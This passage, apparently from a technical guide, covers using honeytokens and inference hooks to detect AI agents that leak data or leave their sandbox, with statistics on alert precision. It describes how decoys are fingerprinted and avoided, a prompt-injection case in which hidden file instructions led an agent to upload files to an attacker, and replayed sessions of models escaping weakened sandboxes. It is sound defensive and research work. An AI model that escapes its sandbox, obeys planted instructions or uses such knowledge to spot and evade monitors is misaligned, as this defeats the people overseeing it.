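Better detection would barely improve precision in this example. Pogorelec reports that honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of the sandbox escapes that Anthropic recorded in deliberately weakened environments. Raising detection from 80% to 93% would increase precision only from 3.8% to 4.4%. Cutting benign triggers by a factor of 100 instead would increase it to 80%.

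At 15 minutes each, 104 alerts a day would take 26 hours of staff time. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, argues that the future of decoys depends on how much attention defenders can spare. He cites an analyst's 2018 remark that companies saw decoys as one more thing on their network to deal with. A smaller office with 200 runs a day and a trigger rate of 0.1% would get about one false alarm every five days, so staff could investigate every alert properly even if nearly all were false.

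Requiring two tokens to fire in the same run can greatly raise precision, but the gain is smaller if the same benign task can trigger both. Suppose each token fires in 0.1% of clean runs and 80% of incidents, and the two detect incidents independently. Together they detect 64% of incidents, or 3.2 a day. If their benign triggers are also independent, both fire in one clean run in a million, and precision is about 97%. But if folder summaries cause all the benign triggers, and one in ten of the summaries that open the first decoy also opens the second, there are about ten false alarms a day and precision is 24%. The two tokens should therefore be in places that no ordinary task reads together.

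Precision also varies between kinds of token. Suppose decoy files produce all 100 false alarms and one of the four real alerts, while decoy logins produce the other three. Overall precision is still 4%, but all the login alerts are real, compared with about 1% of the file alerts. If an auditor reports only the overall figure, staff can't tell from it that they should check the login alerts first.

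Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes many runs. If 5,000 clean tasks produce no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.06%. At 100,000 runs a day, there could still be 60 false alarms a day, and precision could be as low as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean runs without a false alarm, or three days of this company's traffic.

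## How tokens are recognised and avoided

A false alarm leaves a record that staff can check. A miss leaves nothing, and one cause of misses is that someone recognises the token and leaves it alone. Network defenders have worked on this problem for years, and the clues that have exposed their decoys fall into a few groups:

| Clue | Example | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared format or issuer | Every decoy file comes from one template | Use several templates and issue decoys from ordinary accounts |
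| Odd statistics | One memorable password among random-looking ones | Draw decoys from the same supply as real items |
| Stale surroundings | A login that nobody has used for six months | Update dates and surrounding material |
| Signs that the real item works | Only the real login appears in a backup program's settings | Remove the sign, or give decoys a similar one |

### Guessing which password is real

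Honeywords allow an unusually exact measurement of recognition, because a thief who can't tell the real password from its 19 decoys should pick it only 5% of the time. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested the four main decoy generators that Juels and Rivest had suggested for ordinary login pages, using 104 million real passwords from ten leaked collections. Every simulated thief had the stolen list and knew how the site made its decoys. The table shows what else each thief had and how often a single guess was right.

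| Thief's other knowledge | Picked the real password |
|---|---|
| None that helps (perfect honeywords) | 5% |
| Other people's leaked passwords | 29–33% |
| Leaked passwords and statistical models of how people choose them | 34–49% |
| The victim's name, birthday and similar details as well | 57–68% |

Against the best-informed thief, the first guess would set off the alarm only 32% to 43% of the time, instead of 95%.

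The attacks work because a few passwords are extremely common, and randomly changing part of a common password usually produces a rare one. Wang and colleagues conclude that random replacement can't make decoys as probable as the password they imitate. Personal details also help the thief because many people include their own in their passwords. The share ranged from 13% on a hacker forum to 51% on a Chinese shopping site.

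In most of the experiments, the thief learned from one half of a site's passwords and attacked the other half. This gave the thief an advantage, because a thief would normally have to learn from a different site. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that some large sites have leaked their passwords more than once.

A thief who can choose among millions of accounts does much better than these averages suggest. In one test, a site with 8.1 million accounts raised a general alarm after 10,000 wrong guesses. With perfect honeywords, the thief should get into about 526 accounts before the alarm. A simple attack pooled the candidates from every account and tried those most common among leaked passwords first. It got into at least 615,664 accounts with each of the four generators.

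Averages can mislead an auditor in the same way. Suppose one token in ten is obvious and the other nine are indistinguishable from authentic documents. In the paired test described earlier, a reader would pick the authentic document 55% of the time, and a test with 40 pairs would usually fail to distinguish that from guessing. The auditor should therefore also check which tokens readers identify most often.

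### Decoys from a common source

Many organisations get their decoys from Canarytokens, a free service run by the security company Thinkst. *Towards Systematic Honeytoken Fingerprinting* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2020) was the first systematic attempt to recognise honeytokens. It sorted tokens by the level at which they work (network, system, file or data) and showed that the service's PDF files, Word files and folders could be recognised. All three contained the service's web address, which they needed to send an alert.

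Hosting the service privately removes the address as a clue but may leave others. *Honeysweeper* (Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023) recognised 14 of the service's 20 token types without setting them off, and several of the clues it used did not depend on the address. Documents of the same type came from one template, so they shared internal details, a small fixed size and dates that were seven years old. The researchers informed the operator and recommended varying the identifiers, randomising the internal details and filling the files with realistic content.

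The 14 are types of token, so the figure doesn't mean 70% of deployed tokens are recognisable. Msaad and colleagues accept that their method can mistake a genuine file for a decoy. Such mistakes matter less to an intruder than to a defender, because an intruder who skips a real file can open another, while touching a decoy may end the intrusion.

#### Cloud keys and secret scanners

The account that issued a cloud key can reveal that the key is a decoy. Ayrey (2024) announced in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches files for exposed credentials, could recognise free Canarytokens decoy keys for Amazon's cloud. The program checks which account issued a key, so it does not need to try the key. Truffle Security, which makes the program, had found that about 500 decoys in public code came from only about half a dozen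 accounts.

Ayrey acknowledged that the feature would help attackers avoid decoys, but he expected them to find the method anyway. He left the accounts behind Thinkst's paid tokens out of the program. The feature also helps defenders, who had been setting off their own decoys whenever they scanned for forgotten passwords.

Thinkst argued in *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) that recognising a token matters only if the attacker can do it without causing an alert. At the time, some of Amazon's functions did not record their use in the usual log, so Thinkst added a second check using Amazon's report of when each key was last used. The report can be four hours late and gives no network address, but it covers uses that the log misses.

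By Thinkst's standard, the 2024 finding was more serious. The second check detects even quiet use of a key, but it cannot detect someone who checks the issuer and never uses the key. The remedy is to change the issuer. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* suggests issuing decoys from an account the organisation owns, and Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a free tool that creates decoy resources inside the customer's account.

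An intrusion at the software company Grafana Labs in April 2025 shows how much the issuer can matter. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), an attacker stole credentials from the company's code repositories and ran TruffleHog to see which ones worked. TruffleHog did not recognise the paid Thinkst keys that the company had planted, so it tried one and set off the alert. Free keys would have produced no alert. Staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

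The Grafana Labs case shows a limit of one of Thinkst's measures against false alarms. *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that Thinkst labels alerts that seem to come from a TruffleHog check, because they don't look like a full attack from what Thinkst can see. At Grafana Labs, a TruffleHog check was the first sign of a real attack. The label helps staff sort alerts, but they still need to find out who ran the scan.

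#### Decoys that behave differently

Some decoys look realistic but can be recognised by their behaviour. Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, studied honeypots (whole decoy computers) that used standard software libraries to handle network connections. These libraries implemented network protocols slightly differently from the systems the honeypots imitated. A single message could distinguish a honeypot from a real system, with false positive and false negative rates of about 1.8% each. Vetterl and Clayton found 7,605 honeypots on the internet this way.

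A decoy login can avoid such errors and still differ from the real one because nothing depends on it. A program uses the real login, a colleague once asked about it, and its date of last use is recent. Faking this evidence of use takes more work than copying a password's format, and an auditor can rarely do it for hundreds of tokens. A few decoys with such evidence may therefore be more useful than many without it.

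### The Tularosa experiment

These studies concern recognising particular decoys, but people may also change their behaviour merely because they know decoys might exist. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports how this knowledge affected professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

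The experiment, known as the Tularosa study, randomly assigned testers to four groups. Each person spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real machines. Two groups also had 50 decoy machines, which answered scans almost exactly like real ones but could not be broken into. One group with decoys and one without received a one-sentence warning: "There may be deception on the network." The analysis included 123 of the 139 testers.

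| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for one well-known attack on real machines, per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Minutes until first decoy alert | | | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | | | 22 | 11 |

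Decoys slowed the testers down. Thirteen people in the groups without decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with six in the groups with decoys. In the decoy groups, about half of the commands that named a machine named a decoy, and every tester set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

The warning did not help testers avoid the decoys. Those who received it set off their first alert nearly nine minutes sooner, chose about twice as many decoys as targets for one common attack tool, and made the least progress against real machines. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". That tester was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

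The warning had no statistically significant effect on testers whose network had no decoys, although some of them blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. One reported that the network was "filled with deception".

The study's design limits how far its results apply. The testers had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer, and they faced no consequences if caught. The paper compares the groups on many measures and leaves out most results that were not significant, so a borderline result such as the nine minutes deserves less confidence than the difference in logins. Its averages are also not fully consistent, since it reports 2.3 and 1.9 successful break-ins for the two decoy groups but 1.4 for the two combined.

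### Deterring is different from measuring

The Tularosa results are good news for a defender, because the warned testers triggered more alerts and got less done, and a warning takes almost no effort to give. The defender doesn't need to know how the testers would have behaved without the warning.

In the study, warning testers increased one kind of contact with decoys and reduced another. Warned testers touched decoys about 17,900 times each on average, against 12,700 for unwarned testers, but only half as many of them tried to log in. An auditor who had data only from warned testers would therefore overestimate how often unwarned testers touch decoys and underestimate how many try to log in. The auditor could not tell the size or direction of these errors without an unwarned group for comparison.

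The tests should therefore match the assistant's normal working conditions. If the office plans to tell its assistant that some files are decoys, hoping to keep it out of the payroll folder, the auditor should include the same instruction in the tests. If the office doesn't plan to, a warning in the test instructions could make the assistant seem more careful than it normally is.

### AI attackers

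Companies that sell decoys have done much of the testing on AI attackers. One of them, Tracebit, is the source of most of the figures below and has a commercial interest in the results. In *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers*, Tracebit calls offensive AI agents an "existential threat" to a company like itself and says it did the research because customers were asking whether its product still worked.

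Tracebit ran the ARTEX attack framework 59 times, and every run touched a decoy. The median time to the first touch ranged from 1.5 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to 12.5 minutes with its GPT-6 Astra. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) also reports that agents touched its decoys in 100% of tests on its own networks, but does not give the number of runs.

These results show that decoys can detect an intrusion, but they are much weaker evidence on whether agents recognise individual decoys. Suppose an environment has nine decoys, and an agent independently recognises and avoids each one half the time. The agent would still touch at least one decoy in 99.8% of runs, and the chance of detecting it in all 59 runs would be 89%. An auditor with a single decoy in the payroll folder would miss half of the same agent's visits to that folder.

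An earlier Tracebit benchmark covered ten models and 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of the runs in which the agent took over the environment, typically eight minutes before its first critical action.

Tracebit's tests also show that agents, like people, can change their behaviour when they believe decoys are present:

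| What Tracebit added | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that there might be deception | 20% of runs ended in full compromise | 3% |
| A false report calling real targets decoys | 39 of 40 runs reached an objective | 2 of 40 |

The first row comes from Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere* (2026). The second comes from *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) and covers four of the seven models tested there. In the second case, some agents believed the report and left alone targets they could have broken into. Their behaviour depended on what they believed was a decoy, whether or not they were right.

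A fall from 20% to 3% in completed attacks is excellent for a defender, but it doesn't show how often agents recognised the decoys. Hinted agents might have avoided the decoys, given up early or wasted time being suspicious. The difference matters to an auditor because only avoidance directly reduces the number of alerts a decoy produces per visit.

The results also vary with the software around the model. With all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, Astra reached an objective in eight of ten runs in the October study and in none of ten under ARTEX. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a published result for a model applies to an assistant built on it. Tracebit also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects research like its own to enter models' training data soon.

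An attacker's agent is a poor substitute for an organisation's own agent. It searches an unfamiliar network for anything valuable, so it comes across many decoys in a short time. The office assistant has a narrow job and may come across one decoy a month, but it returns to the same mailbox and wiki every day and keeps notes. Any agent may notice a token and change its behaviour, and the auditor can't infer how often the assistant does this from the rate at which attacking agents touch decoys.

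### Estimating misses with blind trials

The auditor can estimate the effect of recognition by comparing decoys with ordinary files. In a blind trial, the people running the tasks and reading the results don't know which items are decoys until the end. For the payroll folder, it could work like this:

1. A colleague collects 400 pairs of similar, harmless files that no test task requires, and places them in a test copy.
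2. The colleague picks one file from each pair at random, turns it into a decoy, and keeps the list.
3. The auditor runs the tasks while the file server records every file the assistant opens.
4. The colleague reveals the list, and the auditor compares the two groups.

Suppose the assistant opens 30 of the ordinary files (7.5%) and 12 of the decoys (3%). The decoy rate would then understate how often it opens files it doesn't need. It opens decoys 40% as often as similar files, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 77%. Because the colleague chose the decoys at random, the only likely explanations for the difference are chance and the changes made to those files.

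The alerts need a separate blind trial because an alert can fail even when the assistant opens a decoy. The colleague opens 40 decoys at times the auditor doesn't know, and the auditor reports which ones raised an alert. If 34 did, the miss rate is 15%, with an interval of about 7% to 29%. Together, the two trials suggest that the tokens detect 34% (0.40 × 0.85) of the accesses they should. The earlier formula for leaked credentials needs a similar correction because it assumes that nobody can tell the decoys from real credentials.

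Comparing files cannot detect whether the assistant is behaving more carefully throughout because the whole test looks artificial. It would then open fewer files of both kinds, and the comparison would show no difference. Tracebit found that agents had noticed its simulated Amazon environment was fake, and that some had found access left behind by agents in earlier runs. Tracebit now starts each run from a clean copy of the environment. An office auditor can do the same, and can build the test copy from ordinary past work instead of invented documents.

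### Varying tokens and protecting the registry

If an auditor has 100 tokens and each design has a 30% chance of being recognisable, using one design for all of them carries a 30% chance of losing every token. With five unrelated designs of 20 tokens each, that chance falls to 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. The designs need to differ in more than wording, because five templates that use the same alert address could all be recognised by that address.

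Using several token designs also helps the auditor detect when agents recognise one of them. If four designs in similar places each produce about ten hits and the fifth produces none, agents may be recognising the fifth, or its alert may be broken, which a positive control will show. The auditor can keep one design in reserve and introduce it later. If the new tokens get many more hits than the old ones in the same places, the old ones have probably become recognisable.

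Grafana Labs recommends telling teams about decoys and posting common token names and locations in the company wiki, so that fewer people set them off by accident. The office assistant also reads the wiki, so following this advice can expose the registry to it. The auditor should keep such notes, along with audit plans, old reports and related emails, where the assistant has no access to them. A separate random token at the top of the registry helps check this, because if that token appears in the assistant's context, the registry has leaked.

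Some security products keep agents away from decoys. Tracebit, for example, lets customers register their approved coding agents and then steers them away from its canaries. An auditor testing those agents should turn this feature off in the test copy.

### Silence is not proof

The higher the miss rate, the less an auditor can infer from a silent token. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant habitually opens payroll files. If a test would detect the habit 95% of the time, a silent result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the test would detect it only 34% of the time, as in the blind trials above, the chance falls to about 14%.

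Repeating the test helps if misses are independent. If each test has a 34% chance of detecting the assistant's habit, ten tests in a row would all miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But if the assistant recognises a particular kind of token every time, ten tests with that kind that detect nothing are no more informative than one. The auditor learns more by running fewer tests with different kinds of token.

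## Monitoring deployed agents continuously

A one-off audit covers the assistant only as it was during the test. The provider may later update the model, or a colleague may connect a new mailbox, and either can change what the assistant reads and sends. Continuous monitoring leaves honeytokens in the live system and searches for them in every model request and outgoing message.

Live monitoring covers less than a full audit because false facts and test instructions stay in the test copy. Measuring influence still requires comparison runs there. The tokens in the live system are random strings, decoy records and decoy logins, which can measure reach, outflow and out-of-scope access.

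### From registry to positive control

The working system has eight parts, in this order:

1. The auditor enters each token in the registry with its label, place, purpose, planting date and expiry date, and a rule for what staff do if it fires.
2. The auditor plants the token and checks that ordinary tasks still work.
3. One program searches every request before the model receives it, and others search every sink.
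4. A match sends an alert with the token's label, the time, the session and the point where the match occurred.
5. Someone groups alerts that came from the same reading, then decides whether the cause was a positive control, a benign trigger or the event the token was meant to detect.
6. Staff follow the written rule for that token.
7. The auditor replaces tokens that have expired or that an outsider may have obtained.
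8. The auditor triggers tokens on purpose, on a schedule, to check that steps 3 to 5 still work.

Whether a match should raise an alert depends on where the token was planted. A token from the payroll folder should not appear in any request, so any match raises an alert. A mailbox token will appear in requests every day, so the program should count those matches and raise an alert only when the token appears in a message to an outsider. If the auditor put mailbox tokens on the payroll list by mistake and turned on blocking, the assistant could no longer read its mail.

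Step 3 has to include destinations that staff already trust. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a weakness that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Hidden instructions in a workspace file led the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and the service was on the approved list. Searching the uploaded text could have revealed a honeytoken planted in those files.

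Isolating an agent can hide it from monitoring. The same product, Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that the security software on customers' computers cannot inspect. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. An auditor with such a setup should search for honeytokens at points outside the virtual machine, such as the model request and the outgoing network connection.

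### Who may see the tokens

The auditor and one deputy need the whole registry. Staff who handle alerts need only each token's label, location and response rule. The scanning program needs the token strings, or just their hashes where exact matching is enough. Developers can test their changes with their own tokens. No agent should have access to any part of the registry, including a coding agent that maintains the scanner.

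Copies of tokens also accumulate outside the registry. If an alert quotes a token, the string soon appears in a ticket, an email and a chat thread, and the assistant may read all three. Alerts and error messages should therefore use the token's label instead.

A blocked request may still be stored in an agent's logs. In *Does a Claude Code UserPromptSubmit hook keep a blocked prompt out*, a developer writing as rulestack tested a local check in Anthropic's coding tool. None of the six blocked prompts reached the model, but the tool wrote all six to its transcript. The test was small and informal, but anyone can repeat it on their own system by blocking a harmless string and searching the logs for it.

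Discussing an incident in writing can create another source that agents may read. During a security exercise in February 2026, Anthropic staff shared a working attack prompt in an internal chat thread. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the team added a canary string to the thread that would reveal if anything picked it up. An office can add a canary string to any incident notes that its assistant can read.

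After each alert, staff should save one copy of the token as evidence, then search the assistant's memory store and delete the rest. If the assistant has copied a payroll token into a note that loads at the start of every session, the token will keep firing until somebody deletes the note.

To keep tokens out of training data, the office should filter every current and retired token from any logs it uses to train a model. It should also choose a provider that agrees not to train on its requests. Dragos's results are a reason not to rely on a privacy setting alone. Published audit results should use made-up examples instead of live tokens.

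### Checking a request before the model reads it

Anthropic released a way to do this search, called inference hooks, on 5 August 2026. It is available to organisations that use Claude Enterprise, the company's product for large customers. Levi (2026), in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, reviewed how it works:

1. Before the model runs, Anthropic sends the conversation so far to a server that the customer or its security supplier operates.
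2. That server searches the text and answers "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "deny", the request never reaches the model and the user gets a message about the block.
4. When an agent calls a tool, the result becomes part of the next request, so the server checks it before the model reads it.

The last step makes the hook useful for honeytokens because the contents of any decoy file the assistant opens must pass through the check before the model can act on them. The tool call has already happened by then, so a block keeps the contents from the model but cannot undo a command that deleted a file or sent a message.

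Levi also lists what the customer's server does not receive, including system prompts, tool descriptions, the model's hidden reasoning and images. An auditor who relied on the hook alone would miss a token in a screenshot, or in a memory note that the program loads through the system prompt. In the August version, the check ran only on the model's input. It would not search the agent's last reply for a token, so the search at each sink is still necessary.

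The check can also fail without anyone noticing. By default, the customer's server has five seconds to answer, and the request goes through if the server is too slow or returns an error. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops calling the server until an administrator steps in. Levi gives the example of nginx, a common web server that by default rejects anything over one megabyte, while a conversation can be up to 10 megabytes. The longest conversations, which contain the most material, would then go through unsearched.

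Searching for fixed strings is unlikely to make the server slow. Anthropic released a program for this, and according to Pogorelec, the company puts its speed at hundreds of megabytes per second on each processor core. At 200 megabytes per second, searching a 10-megabyte conversation takes 0.05 seconds. A server that uses another language model to judge the whole conversation could easily exceed the time limit.

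#### Anthropic's advice on placement and length

The honeytoken work that Anthropic published in December 2026 uses this hook with a list of strings that cause a refusal. An organisation plants the strings in places its agents should never read, and the server denies any request that contains one. Pogorelec gives four such places:

- folders outside the part of the file system that the sandbox shares
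- entries in a store of passwords and keys for server software
- the names of servers on which agents should never run
- network services outside the agent's assigned scope

The server name works well as a honeytoken because it needs no decoy file. Many routine commands print the name of the machine they run on, so an agent on the wrong server may bring the token into its context without looking for anything.

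Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters that are still short enough to survive when a program cuts off long output. Eight characters are enough for a small office, but a company on the scale of the earlier example, with 1,000 tokens, could expect several accidental matches a day. If blocking is on, each match would stop somebody's work. Sixteen characters avoid this problem and are still short.

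### The replay of recorded escapes

Anthropic tested the method on sessions from Siren, an evaluation that O'Rahilly and Kaviani built to study what models do when they leave a sandbox and why (*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. It has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandbox environments, and most scenarios contain a lure to encourage the model to leave. Each weakened sandbox ran inside a second, hardened one with no internet access, so a model could leave the first without reaching anything real.

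The researchers counted an escape when a tripwire outside the inner sandbox fired. They then replayed the recorded sessions and checked how often a honeytoken appeared in the model's context, which would have caused the hook to block the request.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,753 |
| Recorded escape | 1,294 |
| Escape in which the hook would have blocked a request | 1,209 |
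| Escape with no block | 85 |

The hook would therefore have interrupted 1,209 of 1,294 escapes, or 93%. In 11 of the 1,209, the block would have come after the model had already seen the secret, which can happen when an agent reads the secret in one step and the token in the next. Leaving out those 11 lowers the rate only slightly, to 92.6%, but for a stolen password, a late block may be no better than no block. To reduce such cases, an auditor can put the token in the same file as the secret, or in a file the agent would have to read first.

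The 95% interval for the 93% figure is about 92% to 95%, but this assumes the sessions are independent. They share 26 environments, and all 85 misses could have come from two or three of them. An organisation whose network resembled one of those could have a far higher miss rate than the average.

The weakened environments also make the figures less representative of ordinary use. The model escaped in 74% of the replayed sessions, whereas O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, even in scenarios built to tempt them, so the 74% should not be taken as an escape rate for current models. The lures may also have made the tokens more effective, because the people who build a lure know where an agent is likely to go, while an auditor in a real company has to guess.

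A replay also leaves out everything that happens after the first block, because nothing interrupted the model in the recorded sessions. A live agent would get an error, and it might stop, report the problem or carry on with the task in another way. Only a live trial can measure how often each occurs. It would also include slow servers, failed checks and requests outside the hook's coverage. An auditor would also want to measure how often false alarms occur, which means running agents on thousands of ordinary tasks with the tokens in place.

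O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures other than honeytokens, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the frequency of escapes in Siren by up to 96%. If an office adopts such a measure while its tokens are in place, alerts should fall because the agent is behaving better. The auditor should record the date of the change, since the drop could otherwise be mistaken for a broken scanner.

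### Blocking or recording silently

An outsider could misuse blocking. Anyone who learns a blocked string can email it to the office, and the hook will stop the assistant when the assistant reads the message. If the assistant has copied the string into memory, a single email could stop every later session.

Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a similar problem with a public test string, which Anthropic published so that developers could check how their programs handled a refusal. The string caused a refusal wherever it appeared, so text from a stranger could interrupt someone else's session. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026. An organisation's own tokens carry less risk as long as they stay secret, partly because they affect only that organisation's requests.

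Pogorelec reports that customers can restore service by rotating an exposed token, which means replacing it with a new one. The order matters, because removing the old token first leaves a gap:

1. Plant the new token and add it to the scanner.
2. Trigger it once as a positive control.
3. Take the old token off the blocking list, and remove it from its place and from memory.
4. Keep searching for the old token silently for several months.

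Step 4 takes almost no effort and can help an investigation. If the old string turns up again, someone still has a copy, and the registry shows when that string was in use. If the office changes its tokens every month, the token in a leaked file also shows the month someone copied it.

Rotating the tokens does not fix the original exposure. If the assistant can read the registry, the new token will leak the same way the old one did. If the auditor changes every decoy on the first of the month and nothing else, the modification dates reveal which files are decoys, so the auditor should update some ordinary files on the same day.

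Blocking also stops the office from seeing whether the assistant would use a decoy login. Suppose that in a month of silent recording, the assistant opens a decoy payroll file in 12 tasks and tries the login inside it in five. The office then turns on blocking, and the next month the assistant opens the file in 12 tasks but never tries the login, because the hook kept the login from the model. The assistant might still try the next login it finds.

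*Honeypots for AI Agents* makes a good case for a silent period, arguing that watching what agents try to access, even for legitimate reasons, shows where their permissions should end. If an assistant keeps opening the payroll folder to look for staff phone numbers, the best fix may be to move the phone list. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, reports that inference hooks have a "shadow mode", which allows every request while recording what the check would have done. Customers can then apply the check to a growing percentage of requests.

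Auditors can sensibly record silently in the test copy, where the assistant can't cause harm, and block in the live system wherever a single event could be serious. A token in an outgoing email is a special case, because the program can hold the message until someone looks at it. The auditor then learns what the assistant tried to send before the message can cause harm.

### Official guidance and the problem of upkeep

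Governments have begun to recommend decoys, mainly for catching human intruders. Starks reports that CISA's 22-page *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response* grew out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters and penetration testers. Chris Butera, acting head of its cybersecurity division, called decoys a "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" way to find intruders already inside a network. The guidance therefore rests on professional experience and is unlikely to include a detection rate for AI agents.

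According to Zorz, CISA also wants a tripwire to reflect a realistic threat, be detectable with the monitoring an organisation already has, and come with a clear response procedure. The response procedure is the easiest of these to postpone, but a decoy login that meets every other condition offers no protection if its alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads.

The guidance advises organisations to reuse tools they already own, including those that manage accounts and prevent data loss. It leaves luring intruders into a controlled environment for study until later, because that requires isolated systems and skilled staff. An agent auditor must likewise choose between blocking and watching, and a small office can reasonably watch only in the test copy. In CISA's worked example, a medium-sized water company tests its decoys with simulated attacks and then adjusts them.

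The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run field trials of deception, and Zeltser quotes its conclusion that there is "a compelling case for increasing the use of cyber deception". This is encouraging because the NCSC is a public body with nothing to sell. But the conclusion is about deception as a whole, so an office can't use it to estimate how many leaks its own tokens would catch.

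Zeltser likes decoys but doubts that they will become standard. He has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them. Earlier waves of products faded, and larger companies bought four of the five leading vendors on one analyst's 2021 list. He cites 2019 advice from Augusto Barros of the research firm Gartner that buyers should check vendors' claims about how many hours it takes to maintain decoys. ITPro notes that even ready-made products need careful placement, tuning and ongoing maintenance.

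These doubts are fairly serious for agents, because an office may change its assistant's tools every few weeks, and each change can leave a token where the agent no longer looks or add a source that has no token. Staff will also probably pay less attention to alerts that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

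Zeltser suggests adding decoys to projects that already have people's attention, such as work on passwords or AI agents. The office could make planting a token a step in its checklist for connecting the assistant to a new source. An office that can spare two hours a month is better off maintaining five tokens than planting 50 and forgetting where they are.

### What a quiet month supports

Suppose the tokens produce no alerts. If each of n real opportunities leads to an event with probability p, and the tokens detect an event with probability d, the chance of complete silence is

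(1 − pd)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which silence would have only a 5% chance. For small pd, the expression is close to e^(−npd), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so

p ≤ 3 / (nd), approximately.

With 300 opportunities and a detection rate of 0.8, the bound is 3/240, or 1.25%. Perfect detection would lower it only to 1%. Multiplying the 1.25% bound by the 300 opportunities gives 3/0.8, so the absence of detections is compatible with up to nearly four events.

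Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and the review began on 23 July. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. With d = 0.8, an auditor would need about 88,000 opportunities without an alert to bring the upper bound down to that rate. Three hundred tasks without an alert give a bound nearly 300 times higher.

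The detection rate, d, has to account for every way a token can fail to reveal a leak, but positive controls test only the scanner and the alert. If the assistant also recognises and avoids some decoys, d is lower. With d at 34%, as in the earlier blind trials, the bound for 300 opportunities rises to 2.9%. Successful controls, like an absence of alerts, give only an upper bound. If 20 controls all succeed, the scanner could still be missing up to about 14% of tokens, and showing that it misses less than 5% takes 59 controls without a failure.

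#### Why n is often unknown

Tasks are easy to count, but the assistant may have had a chance to open a decoy in far fewer of them. If it searched the wiki in only 40 of 300 tasks, it had no chance to open a decoy there in the other 260. The bound per wiki search is then 3/(40 × 0.8), or 9.4%.

Hidden instructions are harder to count, because nobody knows how many hostile messages arrived. The auditor can still use all 300 tasks to bound the rate of events *per task*, if next month's tasks are similar. But if no hostile message arrived, this bound doesn't show what the assistant would do with one. To learn that, the auditor has to send a known number of harmless test instructions to the test copy.

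A model update also restarts the count. A month without honeytoken alerts is evidence about the model that was running then, and combining it with results from after the update assumes that the update didn't change the agent's behavior.

#### Looking repeatedly

The 5% error rate applies to one period that the auditor chose in advance. Suppose the true event rate is exactly 1.25%, detection is 80%, and the office runs 300 tasks a month. Each month then has about a 5% chance of producing no detections, and a year has about a 45% chance of including at least one such month. An auditor who checks every month and reports the first one with no detections as evidence that the rate is below 1.25% will therefore be wrong far more often than 5% of the time.

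Starting a new count after every alert causes the same problem, because it leaves out the months with alerts. The auditor can set the reporting date in advance and keep the alerts in the total. With one detected event, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the bound for the same 300 tasks is about 2%. With two events, the 3 becomes 6.3. If the office needs a separate claim every month, it can divide the 5% among the 12 months. The 3 then becomes 5.5, and the bound from a month without alerts rises from 1.25% to 2.3%.

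### A month's plan for the office assistant

Suppose the office runs 200 tasks a day for 20 working days, or 4,000 in the month. The auditor begins with 20 live tokens: five in the payroll folder, five in mail folders, four in the wiki, three in client records that the travel agent never needs, two in memory and one at the top of the registry.

In week 1, the auditor plants the tokens and turns on every scanner in silent mode. The auditor sends one positive control through each scanning point, except the model-request scanner, which gets three: one in a short conversation, one in a conversation longer than a megabyte, and one in the text of an attachment. Dreadnode recommends inert test tokens with readable labels in its manual. These suit the first controls because anyone who finds one can tell it is a test. Later controls, which test the people handling alerts, should look like ordinary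 tokens.

In week 2, the system continues to record silently. Staff sort the alerts by cause, and the auditor moves decoys that ordinary tasks keep touching. By Friday, every token has a written rule.

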